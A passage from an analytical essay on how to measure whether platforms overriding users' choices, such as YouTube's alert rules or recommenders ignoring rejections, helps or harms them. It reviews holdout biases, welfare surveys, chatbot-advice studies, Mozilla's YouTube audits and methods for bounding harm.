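### Where holdouts go wrong

On a personalised service, the recommender learns along with the users. While one group lives with B, the recommender collects data on their behaviour and adjusts what it shows them. The group that gets B for a day still has profiles built under A. Some of the 0.4 may therefore come from the recommender adapting to B, and a post-period has the same problem if the profiles carry over. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that personalisation biases the cookie-cookie-day comparison, and proposes experiments that also intervene in the personalisation. For example,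 a company might serve some long-exposed users from the profiles they had before B. If their sessions fell from 5.4 to 5.1, about 0.3 of the 0.4 would come from changes in the recommender and 0.1 from changes in the users.

Churn, or users leaving, can change a group's average even if no remaining user behaves differently. Suppose 100 people average 5 sessions a week, and an override drives away 20 of them who averaged only 2. The remaining 80 average 5.75, which looks like a gain of 0.75. If the company counts those who left as zero, the average is 4.6, a loss of 0.4. A cookie-cookie-day comparison can be biased in the same way, since the unhappiest members of the long-exposed group have had months to leave.

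Simionato and colleagues used two weeks of click data from 41,768 users of a real service to simulate a feature that temporarily raised clicks but made users leave faster. The first week showed a gain of 0.32. The estimated long-term effect, calculated only for users who stayed, was 0.02. But total future clicks, counted as zero after a user left, were 0.70 lower than in the control group. A company that looked only at the first two figures could have launched a harmful feature. Zero is the right count for clicks after a user leaves, but it doesn't measure the user's welfare, since someone who deletes an app may be glad to be rid of it. Surveys also miss people who have left.

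Churn also keeps changing the mix of users for a long time. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a system where new users arrive every period and existing users are less likely to leave if the recommendations are good. On a scale from 0 to 1, recommendation quality is 0.75 for one segment of users and 0.25 for the other. A new algorithm lowers quality for the first segment to about 0.70 and raises it for the second to about 0.44. In a test lasting one period, average quality rises and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%, so the developer would launch the algorithm.

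The decision is a mistake because it eventually lowers the total number of users by about 3.5%. In the long run, the number of users of any type equals the number arriving per period divided by the share leaving per period. Before the change, the well-served segment is three times as large as the other because its members stay longer. A slightly higher rate of leaving shrinks it over many periods, and it eventually loses more users than the other segment gains. Until the seventh period, though, the total stays above its old level. If a period is a month, as it might be for a service with monthly billing, a six-month test could still make the worse algorithm look better. Ma intends the model as a simplification, and real services may settle faster. But users' tastes never change in the model, so a result that drifts for months is not by itself evidence that users have changed.

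Experiments that track people by cookie can also lose track of who is in which group. Microsoft warns that people who clear their cookies may land in the other group on their next visit, and advises using cookies only for short experiments. Facebook (2016) found that slightly over half of its users had more than one cookie in July 2015, so an experiment on cookies could have shown them both versions. This mixing usually makes effects look smaller. If a tenth of the long-exposed group had actually been using A, a true change of 0.4 would appear as 0.36. Keeping only cookies that last for months introduces selection bias, because people who never clear their cookies may be unusual. Assigning people to groups by a hashed account ID avoids most of these problems, provided that they log in.

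Users can also affect one another, which statisticians call interference. If YouTube's rule reduces creators' views, they might upload less, and exempt subscribers would lose those videos too. A holdout can't detect harm that reaches both groups equally. Suppose the missing videos make every subscriber 0.3 points worse off, while quiet phones make the overridden subscribers 0.1 points better off. The experiment would show a gain of 0.1, although the rule left the overridden subscribers 0.2 points worse off overall. Hohnhold and colleagues similarly acknowledge that experiments on cookies don't capture how advertisers and publishers react. Companies can reduce interference by assigning whole countries or communities to one version, but that leaves far fewer units to compare.

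Finally, the rest of the platform still affects people in the holdout. Their recommendations may come from a model trained mostly on people who live with the override. Spotify's *Holdout Group* notes that most organisations also apply bug fixes and legally required changes to the holdout, and that the held-out version drifts so far from the current product that the comparison becomes less useful. Spotify's remedy is to release everyone and start again with a new group. Restarting changes what the experiment measures, because most members of the new holdout will already have lived with the override. The comparison then shows what happens when the company stops overriding them, and they may judge the result by preferences that the override helped to form.

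## What long-term experiments have found about users' welfare

Researchers have studied whether features leave users better off in the long run by asking people how they feel, or how much money they would want in return for giving a product up, rather than relying only on clicks and visits. Most of these experiments changed things that users had never set, such as the number of adverts in a feed, so they don't test overrides directly. But a company testing an override would need the same measures of welfare and would face the same problems with them.

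### Experiments that track use

Facebook's year-long test of fewer notifications is the closest parallel to YouTube's rule. Meta's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta*, kept the test running on a hunch that more satisfied people would eventually use Facebook more. They favoured the most relevant notifications, such as those that a model predicted users would rate 5 out of 5. They reported that satisfaction and use both ended up higher. *Analytics at Meta* reproduces their chart but gives no figures for the initial drop, the eventual gain or the rise in satisfaction, and doesn't say how many users took part or left. The hunch also matters because if teams extend a disappointing test only when they expect a recovery, and write about it only when the recovery comes, readers will overestimate how common recoveries are.

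For Instagram, Meta randomised individual notifications. These were daily digests of new stories, and an older model had sent them to the people most likely to click. Many of those people would have opened Instagram anyway. Meta therefore dropped eligible digests at random with 50% probability, and used the results to train a model that predicts each user's incremental value:

Pr(active | digest sent) − Pr(active | digest dropped)

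Instagram then sends a digest only if its predicted value ranks high enough. In an invented example, a daily user has a 0.96 probability of being active if she gets the digest and 0.95 if she doesn't, while an occasional user's probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30. The older model would rank the daily user higher because she clicks more. The new model ranks the occasional user higher because the digest raises his probability of being active by 0.10 and hers by only 0.01.

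Meta makes the right comparison here, but activity is a doubtful measure of users' welfare. If occasional users are trying to spend less time on Instagram, the digest scores highly because it draws them back. Randomising single notifications also mainly measures their immediate effect, and in Facebook's test the immediate effect of sending fewer notifications was the opposite of the effect after a year.

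Pandora, a music streaming service, gave different groups of listeners different amounts of audio advertising for 21 months. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results. Each additional advert reduced listening by about the same amount, and more adverts led more people to switch to paid subscriptions. The estimated effect on listening was three times as large as the estimate a month-long experiment would have produced. The switching is better evidence about welfare than the drop in listening, because the people who switched paid at least partly to avoid the adverts.

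A large Chinese short-video app ran an experiment that aimed to improve users' welfare by encouraging them to sleep, but it increased their late-night use (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*). The app had 28 celebrities record messages telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, its recommender gave these videos a small boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users in the boosted group with 100,000 users outside it and found that the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

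They think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had seldom shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether those users would like them. Once they watched the reminders, it started showing them more related content. In support, they found that a category's share of the feed tended to grow more if fans of celebrity videos also saw a lot of it. But the results match this explanation only loosely. Over the following eight weeks, the share of games rose by 3.9% and that of celebrity entertainment itself by only 0.6%. The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. A reminder reached only 18% of the boosted group, against 2% of the control group. If the whole effect came from seeing a reminder, then a video that generally ran for under thirty seconds nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the boost.

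The effect outlasted the treatment, as in a post-period, so something else must have changed, possibly the users' habits, the recommender's model of them, or both. Luo and colleagues measured only engagement and left the effect on welfare open. The campaign failed at its own aim, since people used the app more at night, but they may also have been watching videos they liked better.

### Asking how much money people would want

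Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. Economists like it because it combines everything a person gets from a product into a single number, including benefits that don't show up as time spent. People also have a reason to answer honestly if some of the offers are real.

Facebook's advertising holdout was an unusually large test. Since 2013 the company has kept 0.5% of users free of newsfeed adverts, though they may still see a few elsewhere, such as banners on the desktop site. Each account stays in the same group permanently. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues report in a later version of their paper that Facebook surveyed users from both groups in thirteen countries in spring 2022. It offered each user one of nine amounts between $5 and $100, chosen at random, to deactivate their account for a month. Respondents knew that Facebook would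 honour a random selection of the accepted offers. Someone who would want $40 therefore has no reason to accept $30, or to refuse $50 and risk missing out on money she would prefer to Facebook.

Each answer shows only whether a person's price is above or below the offer. To estimate the median price, Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve for how refusals fall as the offer rises:

Pr(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b ln(offer))))

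Half of the users refuse when a + b ln(offer) = 0, so the median willingness to accept is e^(−a/b). Among 53,083 respondents it came to $31.95 without adverts and $31.04 with them. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). Its 95% confidence interval runs from users without adverts valuing Facebook $1.25 less to their valuing it $3.06 more. (The paper labels the interval with the opposite sign, which can't be right given the two medians.)

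The smallest difference that the study had an 80% chance of detecting was $3.18 a month, about a tenth of the median valuation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore conclude that any harm from adverts is probably small, or that benefits such as finding useful products offset it. A loss of $3 would be less trivial relative to what the adverts earn, since Facebook's revenue at the time also averaged $3.18 per user per month worldwide, although it was $16.10 in the US and Canada.

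Users with adverts also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the valuations show no clear loss. The adverts may have sent people to other sites, or replaced posts that would have kept them longer. An analyst who had only the time figure might have concluded that adverts make Facebook noticeably worse.

### How far to trust the Facebook result

Among users who saw the invitation, 3.1% of those without adverts completed the survey, against 2.4% of those with them. Both rates are normal for surveys on Facebook, but the gap could bias the comparison. Adverts might make some people impatient with anything at the top of their feed. If those people also value Facebook less and skip the survey, the median for the group with adverts comes out too high and hides some of the harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in age, number of friends, recent activity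 and other recorded traits, but they could not weight for irritation. They found little sign that adverts had driven people off Facebook. The median account age was only 11 days higher among respondents with adverts than among those without.

Both median account ages were above 11 years, so over half of the respondents had joined before the holdout began in 2013. Yet the paper says that Facebook assigns people when they join and that the group without adverts has never seen any in its newsfeed. That can be true only of newer accounts, unless the older ones somehow avoided adverts before 2013. Splitting the users into thirds by account age showed no significant difference in any third, so this discrepancy probably doesn't affect the result.

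Another doubt is whether people meant what they said. Facebook emailed real offers to 381 users, of whom 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month. Some probably never saw the email, and others may have found that they wanted more money than they had thought. This doubt affects the amounts people stated more than the difference between the groups. The amounts vary a lot between studies anyway. The median was $49 a month among this survey's American respondents, while earlier American studies found $48, $64 and $100.

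Four of the seven authors work for Meta and have a financial interest in it, and a fifth worked there during the research. A finding that adverts do users little harm suits the company, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. The team registered in advance a plan to use each person's answers to two successive offers, but dropped the second answer because people seemed to anchor on the first offer. The paper discloses this change, which is reasonable, and reports that including the second answer also gives no difference.

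The survey didn't mention adverts, and each user priced Facebook as she knew it, so even users who had never seen adverts could answer. But this means each group judged by a standard it formed under its own conditions. Users who see adverts may have learned to scroll past them, and users who don't may take a clean feed for granted. If so, someone whose adverts disappeared might be delighted for a while, and someone who suddenly got them might be annoyed, even though the two groups now give Facebook the same value. Plain indifference to adverts could also explain the survey's result. Swapping some users between the groups and asking them again at intervals would help distinguish the two explanations.

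### Time away changes the price

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) provides direct evidence that how much people value a service depends on their exposure to it. In a randomised experiment, some users deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less and used it much less.

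Both groups were pricing the same product, and they differed systematically only in that one had just spent four weeks without it. The amount people would accept to give up Facebook must therefore depend partly on how much they have recently used it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman wants $60 to give up Facebook for a month while she is using it, but only $50 once she has been off it for a while. The lower price may be better informed, because she has learned that she can manage without Facebook. Or she may have lost track of her friends' news and so have less to come back to. Allcott and colleagues take their result to suggest that traditional measures may overstate what consumers gain.

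Their two measures of welfare also gave conflicting results. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the median participant wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for a month, yet going without it made people feel better on average. Perhaps they misjudged how they would feel, or perhaps they also cared about things that a well-being survey doesn't measure, such as keeping up with the news. Participants also knew whether they had deactivated, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

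The timing of a survey can affect how users value what an override took away. If an app holds back someone's alerts for a month and then asks what payment she would want to continue without them, she may ask for less than she would have on the first day. That drop alone would not show that the override had made her better off.

### Products that people use but wish away

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies to a single user who stops seeing adverts while nothing changes for other users. If Facebook removed adverts for everyone, the content on the site would change, and the range and prices of products on sale might change too. They expect at least some of these wider effects to make adverts look more beneficial to users.

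*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports experiments with college students, using real incentives, on TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given, both platforms made the students better off. The effect on welfare was negative once the researchers counted the harm that a popular platform does to people who stay off it. Large shares of active users would have preferred the platform not to exist.

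Suppose a student's life scores 10 if nobody uses the platform, 7 if everyone including her uses it, and 3 if everyone except her uses it. A holdout that takes the platform away from her alone would show that it is worth 7 − 3 = 4 points to her, even though its existence leaves her 10 − 7 = 3 points worse off. Individual holdouts can't reveal that loss, however many there are or however long they run, because her friends stay on the platform. Researchers would have to remove the platform from whole communities to measure it. Individual holdouts could also miss a harm or benefit from an override that affects how people deal with one another, such as a messaging app that delays texts its users wanted to send at once.

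### Studies of AI assistants

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured people's well-being two to three weeks after a chatbot had given them advice. They randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. In the ninth, the control, they talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received tips about hobbies.

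Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, mental health and life satisfaction into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), so the study found no lasting benefit or harm from personal advice compared with a chat about hobbies. Giving the model personal details about the participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and raised later well-being by 0.05, but these participants still ended up no better off than the hobby group.

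At the follow-up, participants also answered the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, those who reported following the advice answered about a point higher than those who did not. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, so a company could not take it as proof that its assistant helps people. People who follow tips may be more motivated to change anyway, or may give the answer they think the researchers expect.

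The control group was just as useful for judging harm. On short screening tests for depression and anxiety, roughly 6–8% of participants in each condition got markedly worse. Without the hobby group for comparison, readers might have blamed the chatbot's advice for the decline among advised users. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. It also tested a single session of advice that people were free to ignore, which is a much weaker intervention than an override.

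In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. One version knew nothing about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile drawn from a survey. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated exposure rather than personalisation. A study that tested only personalised chatbots could have wrongly attributed these changes to personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which letting a chatbot use past conversations had no measured effect on people's social and emotional health but made them more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

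The longest of these studies wasn't randomised. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities, and then again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 37.1% took the second survey, and the correction for the rest depends on a statistical model of who drops out. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are becoming lonelier may turn to chatbots for company.

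*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in a representative US sample talked with a sycophantic AI over three weeks. They became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Yet when people could choose between response styles, a majority preferred the sycophantic AI because it made them feel most understood. A company that went by users' choices would keep the sycophantic style, while one that went by their satisfaction with other people would probably remove it. But the satisfaction scores don't show whether people's conversations with friends got worse or whether they had begun to expect their friends to agree with them as readily as the AI did.

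## Experiments that randomise whether a user's choice is honoured

Few of the long-term experiments tested an override itself. The most direct test is to randomise whether the user's choice is honoured, but only in cases where the system would have overridden it. This measures the effect of overriding in those cases without averaging in cases where the system would have honoured the choice anyway.

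The company has to record each choice before randomising whether to honour it. If it overrides half its users for a month and only then counts the disagreements, it will find fewer in that half, because people stop using a setting once they discover it does nothing. Those who keep using it will be unusually stubborn or annoyed, so comparing the two halves is no longer fair. As in a holdout, only a user's first disagreement with the system fully avoids this problem.

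How often to randomise depends on how long the effects of interest last. Randomising each user once, at her first disagreement with the system, lets the experiment compare people who live with the override for months with people whose choice was honoured. Randomising again at every disagreement produces more data, but everyone then gets a mixture of honoured and overridden choices, so the experiment can only measure effects that fade before the next randomisation.

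### Mozilla's button that did nothing

Mozilla's 2022 audit of YouTube came close to this design without YouTube's cooperation. *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the audit, describes a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video. Mozilla randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, the button did nothing. The sixth group had no button, so that Mozilla could check whether an easier button led people to give more feedback.

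The control arm shows what YouTube recommends to people who tried to get rid of a video but whose request never reached the company.

Between December 2021 and June 2022, the extension collected usable data from 22,722 volunteers, of whom 6,147 rejected a total of 30,314 videos. Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants classified 44,434 of the about 163 million pairs by hand, and a machine-learning model estimated similarity for the rest.

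| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among hand-classified pairs | Share of bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 39% | – |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | about 22% | 43% |

The rates come from Tubefilter (2022), except the last, which follows from the 43% reduction. They are percentages of video pairs, though Tubefilter describes them as percentages of participants.

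These rates are also far higher than those users experience. Mozilla's model put the bad share of all recommendations in the control arm at only about 2.3%. The assistants mostly saw pairs that Mozilla had picked to cover a wide range of predicted similarity, which heavily over-represented bad pairs. Mozilla says comparisons between the arms are still valid, which is probably true of the ranking but less certain for the size of the differences. A bad share of 2.3% would become 39% if bad pairs were about 27 times as likely as acceptable ones to reach the assistants. Correcting for the same selection lowers the rate for "Don't recommend channel" from 22% to about 1.0%, which would mean the button prevented 55% of bad recommendations. Mozilla's conclusion that even the best control prevents less than half therefore depends on how it chose the pairs.

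In the control arm, 0.4% of later recommendations came from the same channel as the rejected video, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of similarity. Among volunteers whose button sent "Don't recommend channel", about 0.1% of later recommendations still came from the rejected channel, even within a week. Some of these volunteers may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

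YouTube replied that its controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because doing so could harm viewers, for example by creating echo chambers. This is partly a disagreement about what users meant, since someone who rejects a horror clip may want no more horror or may just dislike that clip. Mozilla accepts that one rejection need not rule out a whole topic. But YouTube also suggested that viewers would be worse off if it read their rejections broadly. Mozilla can't confirm or refute this, because it measured whether YouTube obeyed users' choices but not whether users were better off as a result.

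Mozilla could have asked volunteers in different arms, some months later, how satisfied they were with YouTube. It would have needed a great many answers to detect a difference, because only 2.3% of recommendations were bad and even the best button prevented only about one unwanted video per hundred recommendations.

Volunteers with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, against 37 for those in the arm without it. A few very active people made this difference too noisy to be statistically significant, but among volunteers who gave no more than 50 pieces of feedback in total, the difference was significant, at 50 against 23 per 1,000 videos. This matters for any experiment of this kind, because a company that treats silence as agreement will miss many disagreements when its buttons are hard to reach.

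### Hiding posts that people click on

Researchers have also used browser extensions to change the feeds themselves. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues, 2022), co-written by Jesse McCrosky, who also worked on the Mozilla audit, reports an experiment that randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) reports that the experiment had 742 users and describes toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile.

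*Essays on Economics of Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2025) reports that users spent about a tenth less time on Facebook and partly made up for it on sites the extension did not alter. They also saw fewer adverts, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that users' own posts became less toxic.

The drop in use could mean that people were worse off or better off. Perhaps the quarrels were the most entertaining thing on Facebook and the site became dull without them. Or perhaps the quarrels had been drawing people into threads they would rather have skipped. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, we can't distinguish the two cases by measuring time spent.

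Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues added a survey experiment that varied how toxic the posts were. They measured whether people clicked to reveal posts, which mainly reflects curiosity. As a proxy for welfare, they used a reading task and asked how much people would want to be paid to transcribe 100 posts. The payment people want reflects how unpleasant the posts are to read. The researchers found that toxicity arouses curiosity, and concluded that it can raise engagement while lowering welfare. Elsewhere, Beknazar-Yuzbashev calls the welfare responses "mixed", which seems the safer description. The transcription task also differs from ordinary use, where people come across a few hostile posts among friends' news.

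The extension hid posts whether or not a person wanted to see them. If the researchers had asked everyone about this before randomising, they could have separated people who wanted the posts from people who were glad to lose them. Only those who wanted the posts had anything like a choice for the extension to override.

The extension itself might also cause part of the drop, because it has to inspect a post before hiding it, which can slow the page down. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments, stresses keeping this delay short. In January 2026 the researchers registered a further trial to test whether delay affects users' experience. They expected no effect but planned to adjust their findings if they found one (AEA RCT Registry, *Perception of browser extension*, 2026).

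A sham override avoids this problem. In a separate experiment with almost 2,000 Facebook users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev describes an extension that replaced some people's targeted adverts with adverts aimed at others. For a comparison group, it replaced each advert with itself. The extension replaced adverts in both groups, so any difference between them should come from which adverts they saw. A company testing an override could likewise make honouring a choice take as long as overriding it and look the same on screen.

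### Trials that record what people would have chosen

In a patient preference trial, people first state which treatment they prefer. Researchers then randomly let some of them have their choice and give the others a treatment picked at random. Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* that researchers use this design because the average from an ordinary randomised trial may mislead if a treatment has different effects on people who would choose it and people who wouldn't.

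Here is an invented example with two versions of a feed, one in order of time and one personalised:

| | Feed in order of time | Personalised feed |
|---|---|---|
| People free to choose | 60% choose it and score 7 | 40% choose it and score 7.5 |
| People who get a feed at random | Score 6.2 | Score 6 |

An ordinary trial would include only the bottom row, and we would conclude from it that the choice of feed hardly matters. But the 6 is an average over two groups. Forty per cent of people wanted the personalised feed, and presumably score 7.5 as they do in the top row. The other 60% wanted the feed in order of time. If their score is y, then 0.6y + 0.4 × 7.5 = 6, so y is 5. Overriding their choice therefore lowers their score by 2 points (7 − 5). By the same calculation, people who wanted the personalised feed lose 2.5 points when they get the other one. Both groups do much worse on average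 without their choice, but the two losses nearly cancel in the ordinary trial.

The calculation assumes that people who want a feed benefit equally whether they choose it or are randomly assigned it. It also works only for two options. With three feeds, the average score for people assigned to any one of them includes two groups who wanted something else, and a single average isn't enough to work out each group's score. Researchers then need to use people's stated preferences. Knox and colleagues show that this requires the strong assumption that any gap between what people say they prefer and what they choose is unrelated to how the treatment would affect them. The assumption may well fail for people who say they prefer documentaries and then pick a comedy. Knox and colleagues therefore offer a way to check how much the results change if it fails, and illustrate the method with a study of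 partisan news.

*Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues, 2019), the companion study, examines whether partisan media polarise people or merely attract people who are already polarised. Researchers face the same ambiguity when users seem to like what a feed shows them. Companies have an advantage over Knox and colleagues because they can observe real choices, such as a changed setting or a rejected video, and record them for everyone before randomising.

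### When a coin makes the decision

Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, applied randomisation to much weightier choices. People came to his website with a decision they were struggling to make, such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship, and he used a virtual coin toss to determine whether to tell them to make the change or leave things as they were. He had 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed people two and six months later.

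Nobody had to obey the coin. After two months, people whom it told to change were 25 percentage points more likely to have done so, but for important decisions the difference was only 11 points. To estimate the effect of the change itself, Levitt divided the difference in happiness by the difference in behaviour:

effect of changing = (happiness after heads − happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

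For important decisions, making a change was estimated to raise happiness at six months by 2.2 points on a 10-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4. The share who made a change was only 11.2 percentage points higher among people told to change, and they were only about 0.24 points happier on average. The estimate is valid only if that whole difference in happiness came from the small minority whom the coin swayed. If being told to change made people 0.05 points happier regardless of what they did next, the estimate would be about 0.45 points too high.

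When users can undo an override, it is safer to compare everyone assigned to the override, including those who switched back, with everyone whose choice the company honoured. If 30% switch back, the company could divide the difference between the groups by 0.7 to estimate the effect on those who kept the override, but this assumes that the override had no effect on those who undid it. It does affect them, because switching back takes effort and they may resent having to do it.

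Levitt's study also has limitations in who took part and who answered. His volunteers were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many followed his *Freakonomics* work. He received only 8,159 surveys at six months. Independent reports from friends or relatives, whom some participants had named, suggested that people who obeyed the coin were more likely to answer (75% against 68% at six months for important decisions). Levitt calculates that this difference might account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at that point. He found no clear sign of a strong bias in the effect on happiness.

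Levitt wanted people who were torn, because either option might be right for them. Overrides usually affect people who have made up their minds, at least enough to press a button or change a setting. His conclusion that people may be too cautious about big changes is therefore weak evidence about whether an app should override them.

Levitt's results for minor decisions, such as going on a diet or dyeing one's hair, are more relevant. Two months later, making the change had raised people's ratings of whether they had decided correctly by 0.29, on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 1 (correct). Its estimated effect on happiness was −0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. General happiness may be too blunt a measure to detect the effects of such small changes. Even so, a company that asked only whether people approved of the decision would have reported a clear success and missed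 that there was no detectable effect on happiness.

### An average gain can hide people who lose

Suppose an experiment finds that 70% of users do well when the system overrides them and 60% do well when it honours their choice. The override looks like an improvement, but it might still have harmed many people. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out how many. A user is harmed if she would have done well with her choice honoured and does badly overridden. If p1 is the share who do well overridden and p0 the share who do well honoured, then:

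max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1)

Here the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 30%. Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 would do well if their choice were honoured and 70 would do well if it were overridden. The experiment would produce the same data whether the override harmed nobody or harmed 30 people. In the first case, the 60 also do well when overridden, and the override helps 10 others. In the second, the 30 who do badly when overridden all come from the 60, so the override harms 30 people and helps 40.

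Information about users can narrow the range. In another invented example, half of these 100 users watch a channel regularly and half have drifted away from it:

| | Do well honoured | Do well overridden | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular viewers | 90% | 80% | 10% to 20% |
| Lapsed viewers | 30% | 60% | 0% to 30% |
| Everyone | 60% | 70% | 5% to 25% |

The average for everyone hasn't changed, but the company now knows that the override harms at least 5% of users. It could stop overriding regular viewers and keep the override for the rest.

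Kallus used a French experiment with unemployed people to estimate a lower bound on the share who would be harmed by replacing private job counselling with public counselling. On average, the switch slightly increased the chance of having a job within six months. Judging from the overall employment rates alone, it could have harmed nobody. When Kallus added information collected about each person beforehand, the lower bound rose above zero, so some people would have found work under the private programme but not under the public one.

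The method can't identify those people individually. It also covers only the people in the experiment, and it needs an outcome that sensibly measures harm.

### Consent, and what people do when they notice

Mozilla's volunteers had opted in, and Mozilla explained publicly that the button would have no effect for some of them. Levitt's participants also gave informed consent, although he deliberately made it hard for them to work out what he was studying. The people who would most hate having their choices ignored are probably the least likely to consent, so an override could appear harmless in the experiment because the people it would harm had stayed away.

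Telling people about each override as it happens would change how they react. As a compromise, a company could ask users in advance whether it may occasionally override a choice at random, without saying when. Consent is less of a problem if the override already applies to everyone, because the experiment only has to give some users what they asked for. YouTube could test its rule about alerts this way without withholding alerts from anyone who would otherwise get them.

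Users may still notice when their choices aren't honoured. Mozilla found that many people tried to control their YouTube recommendations by trial and error, with limited success. Engadget reported that some watched while logged out or through a VPN, which hides where a user is connecting from. Others told Mozilla that they felt powerless, according to The Independent's *YouTube’s ‘dislike’ button has minimal impact on algorithm, researchers say*.

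An evaluation should count this frustration as a harm of overriding, but it can be hard to see in the data. If a user watches while logged out, her account doesn't record it. Someone who gives up on the settings stops registering disagreements, so she begins to look content. Others may exaggerate, for example by rejecting ten videos in the hope of getting rid of two, so their recorded choices no longer show what they want.

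People might also retaliate. In an online experiment with politically conservative participants, Beknazar-Yuzbashev forced some of them to support content moderation decisions they opposed, then measured their attitudes and how they invested money. The backlash was not statistically significant across the whole sample, but it was larger, and in some cases significant, in the subgroup under the strongest pressure. A result that appears only in a subgroup is weak evidence, but it is a reason to look separately at users who keep restoring a setting after the system overrides it.

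## Regret reports and what they can count

In a regret report, users say which experiences they wish had gone differently. Collecting these reports doesn't require a company's cooperation or software that changes what people see, whereas a randomised experiment requires one or the other. ("Regret" here means the feeling, not the machine learning term for how far a system falls short of the best policy.) Regret reports are good for finding bad experiences, but they can miss the harm done when an override keeps something from users, because users may never find out.

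### How Mozilla collected regrets

Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes a study run with an earlier version of RegretsReporter, the browser extension Mozilla later used to test YouTube's buttons. A volunteer who regretted a video could click an icon and fill in a form with an optional category, comment and severity rating. The extension sent Mozilla the video's details and how the volunteer had reached it, for example through a search or a recommendation. Volunteers could also share a trail of up to five YouTube pages they had loaded in the previous five hours. The extension counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones, so Mozilla could calculate rates of regret as well as totals.

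The extension attracted 37,380 volunteers in 190 countries. Between July 2020 and May 2021, only 1,662 of them (4.4%) sent any reports, for a total of 3,362. The others may have regretted nothing, forgotten about the extension or found the form too much trouble.

The rates depend on how Mozilla treated volunteers who sent no reports for a long time. It stopped counting a volunteer's viewing 56 days after their last report, or 56 days after installation if they had never reported anything. If they later sent a report, it counted all their viewing again. Someone who watched ten videos a day for 300 days without reporting any would add 560 videos to the total instead of 3,000. The rule makes sense for people who forgot about the extension, and 91% of volunteers who ever sent a report did so within 56 days of installing it. But it discards months of viewing by people who may have had nothing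 to report, which makes regret look more common than it was.

Mozilla also excluded two volunteers who had filed 231 and 109 reports, because they seemed to use the extension differently from everyone else. The next most active volunteer filed 65. Excluding the top two is reasonable if the aim is to describe typical volunteers. But their 340 reports equal about a tenth of Mozilla's total, so a few people can noticeably change a count of regrets even when tens of thousands take part.

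### Whether people regret recommended videos more

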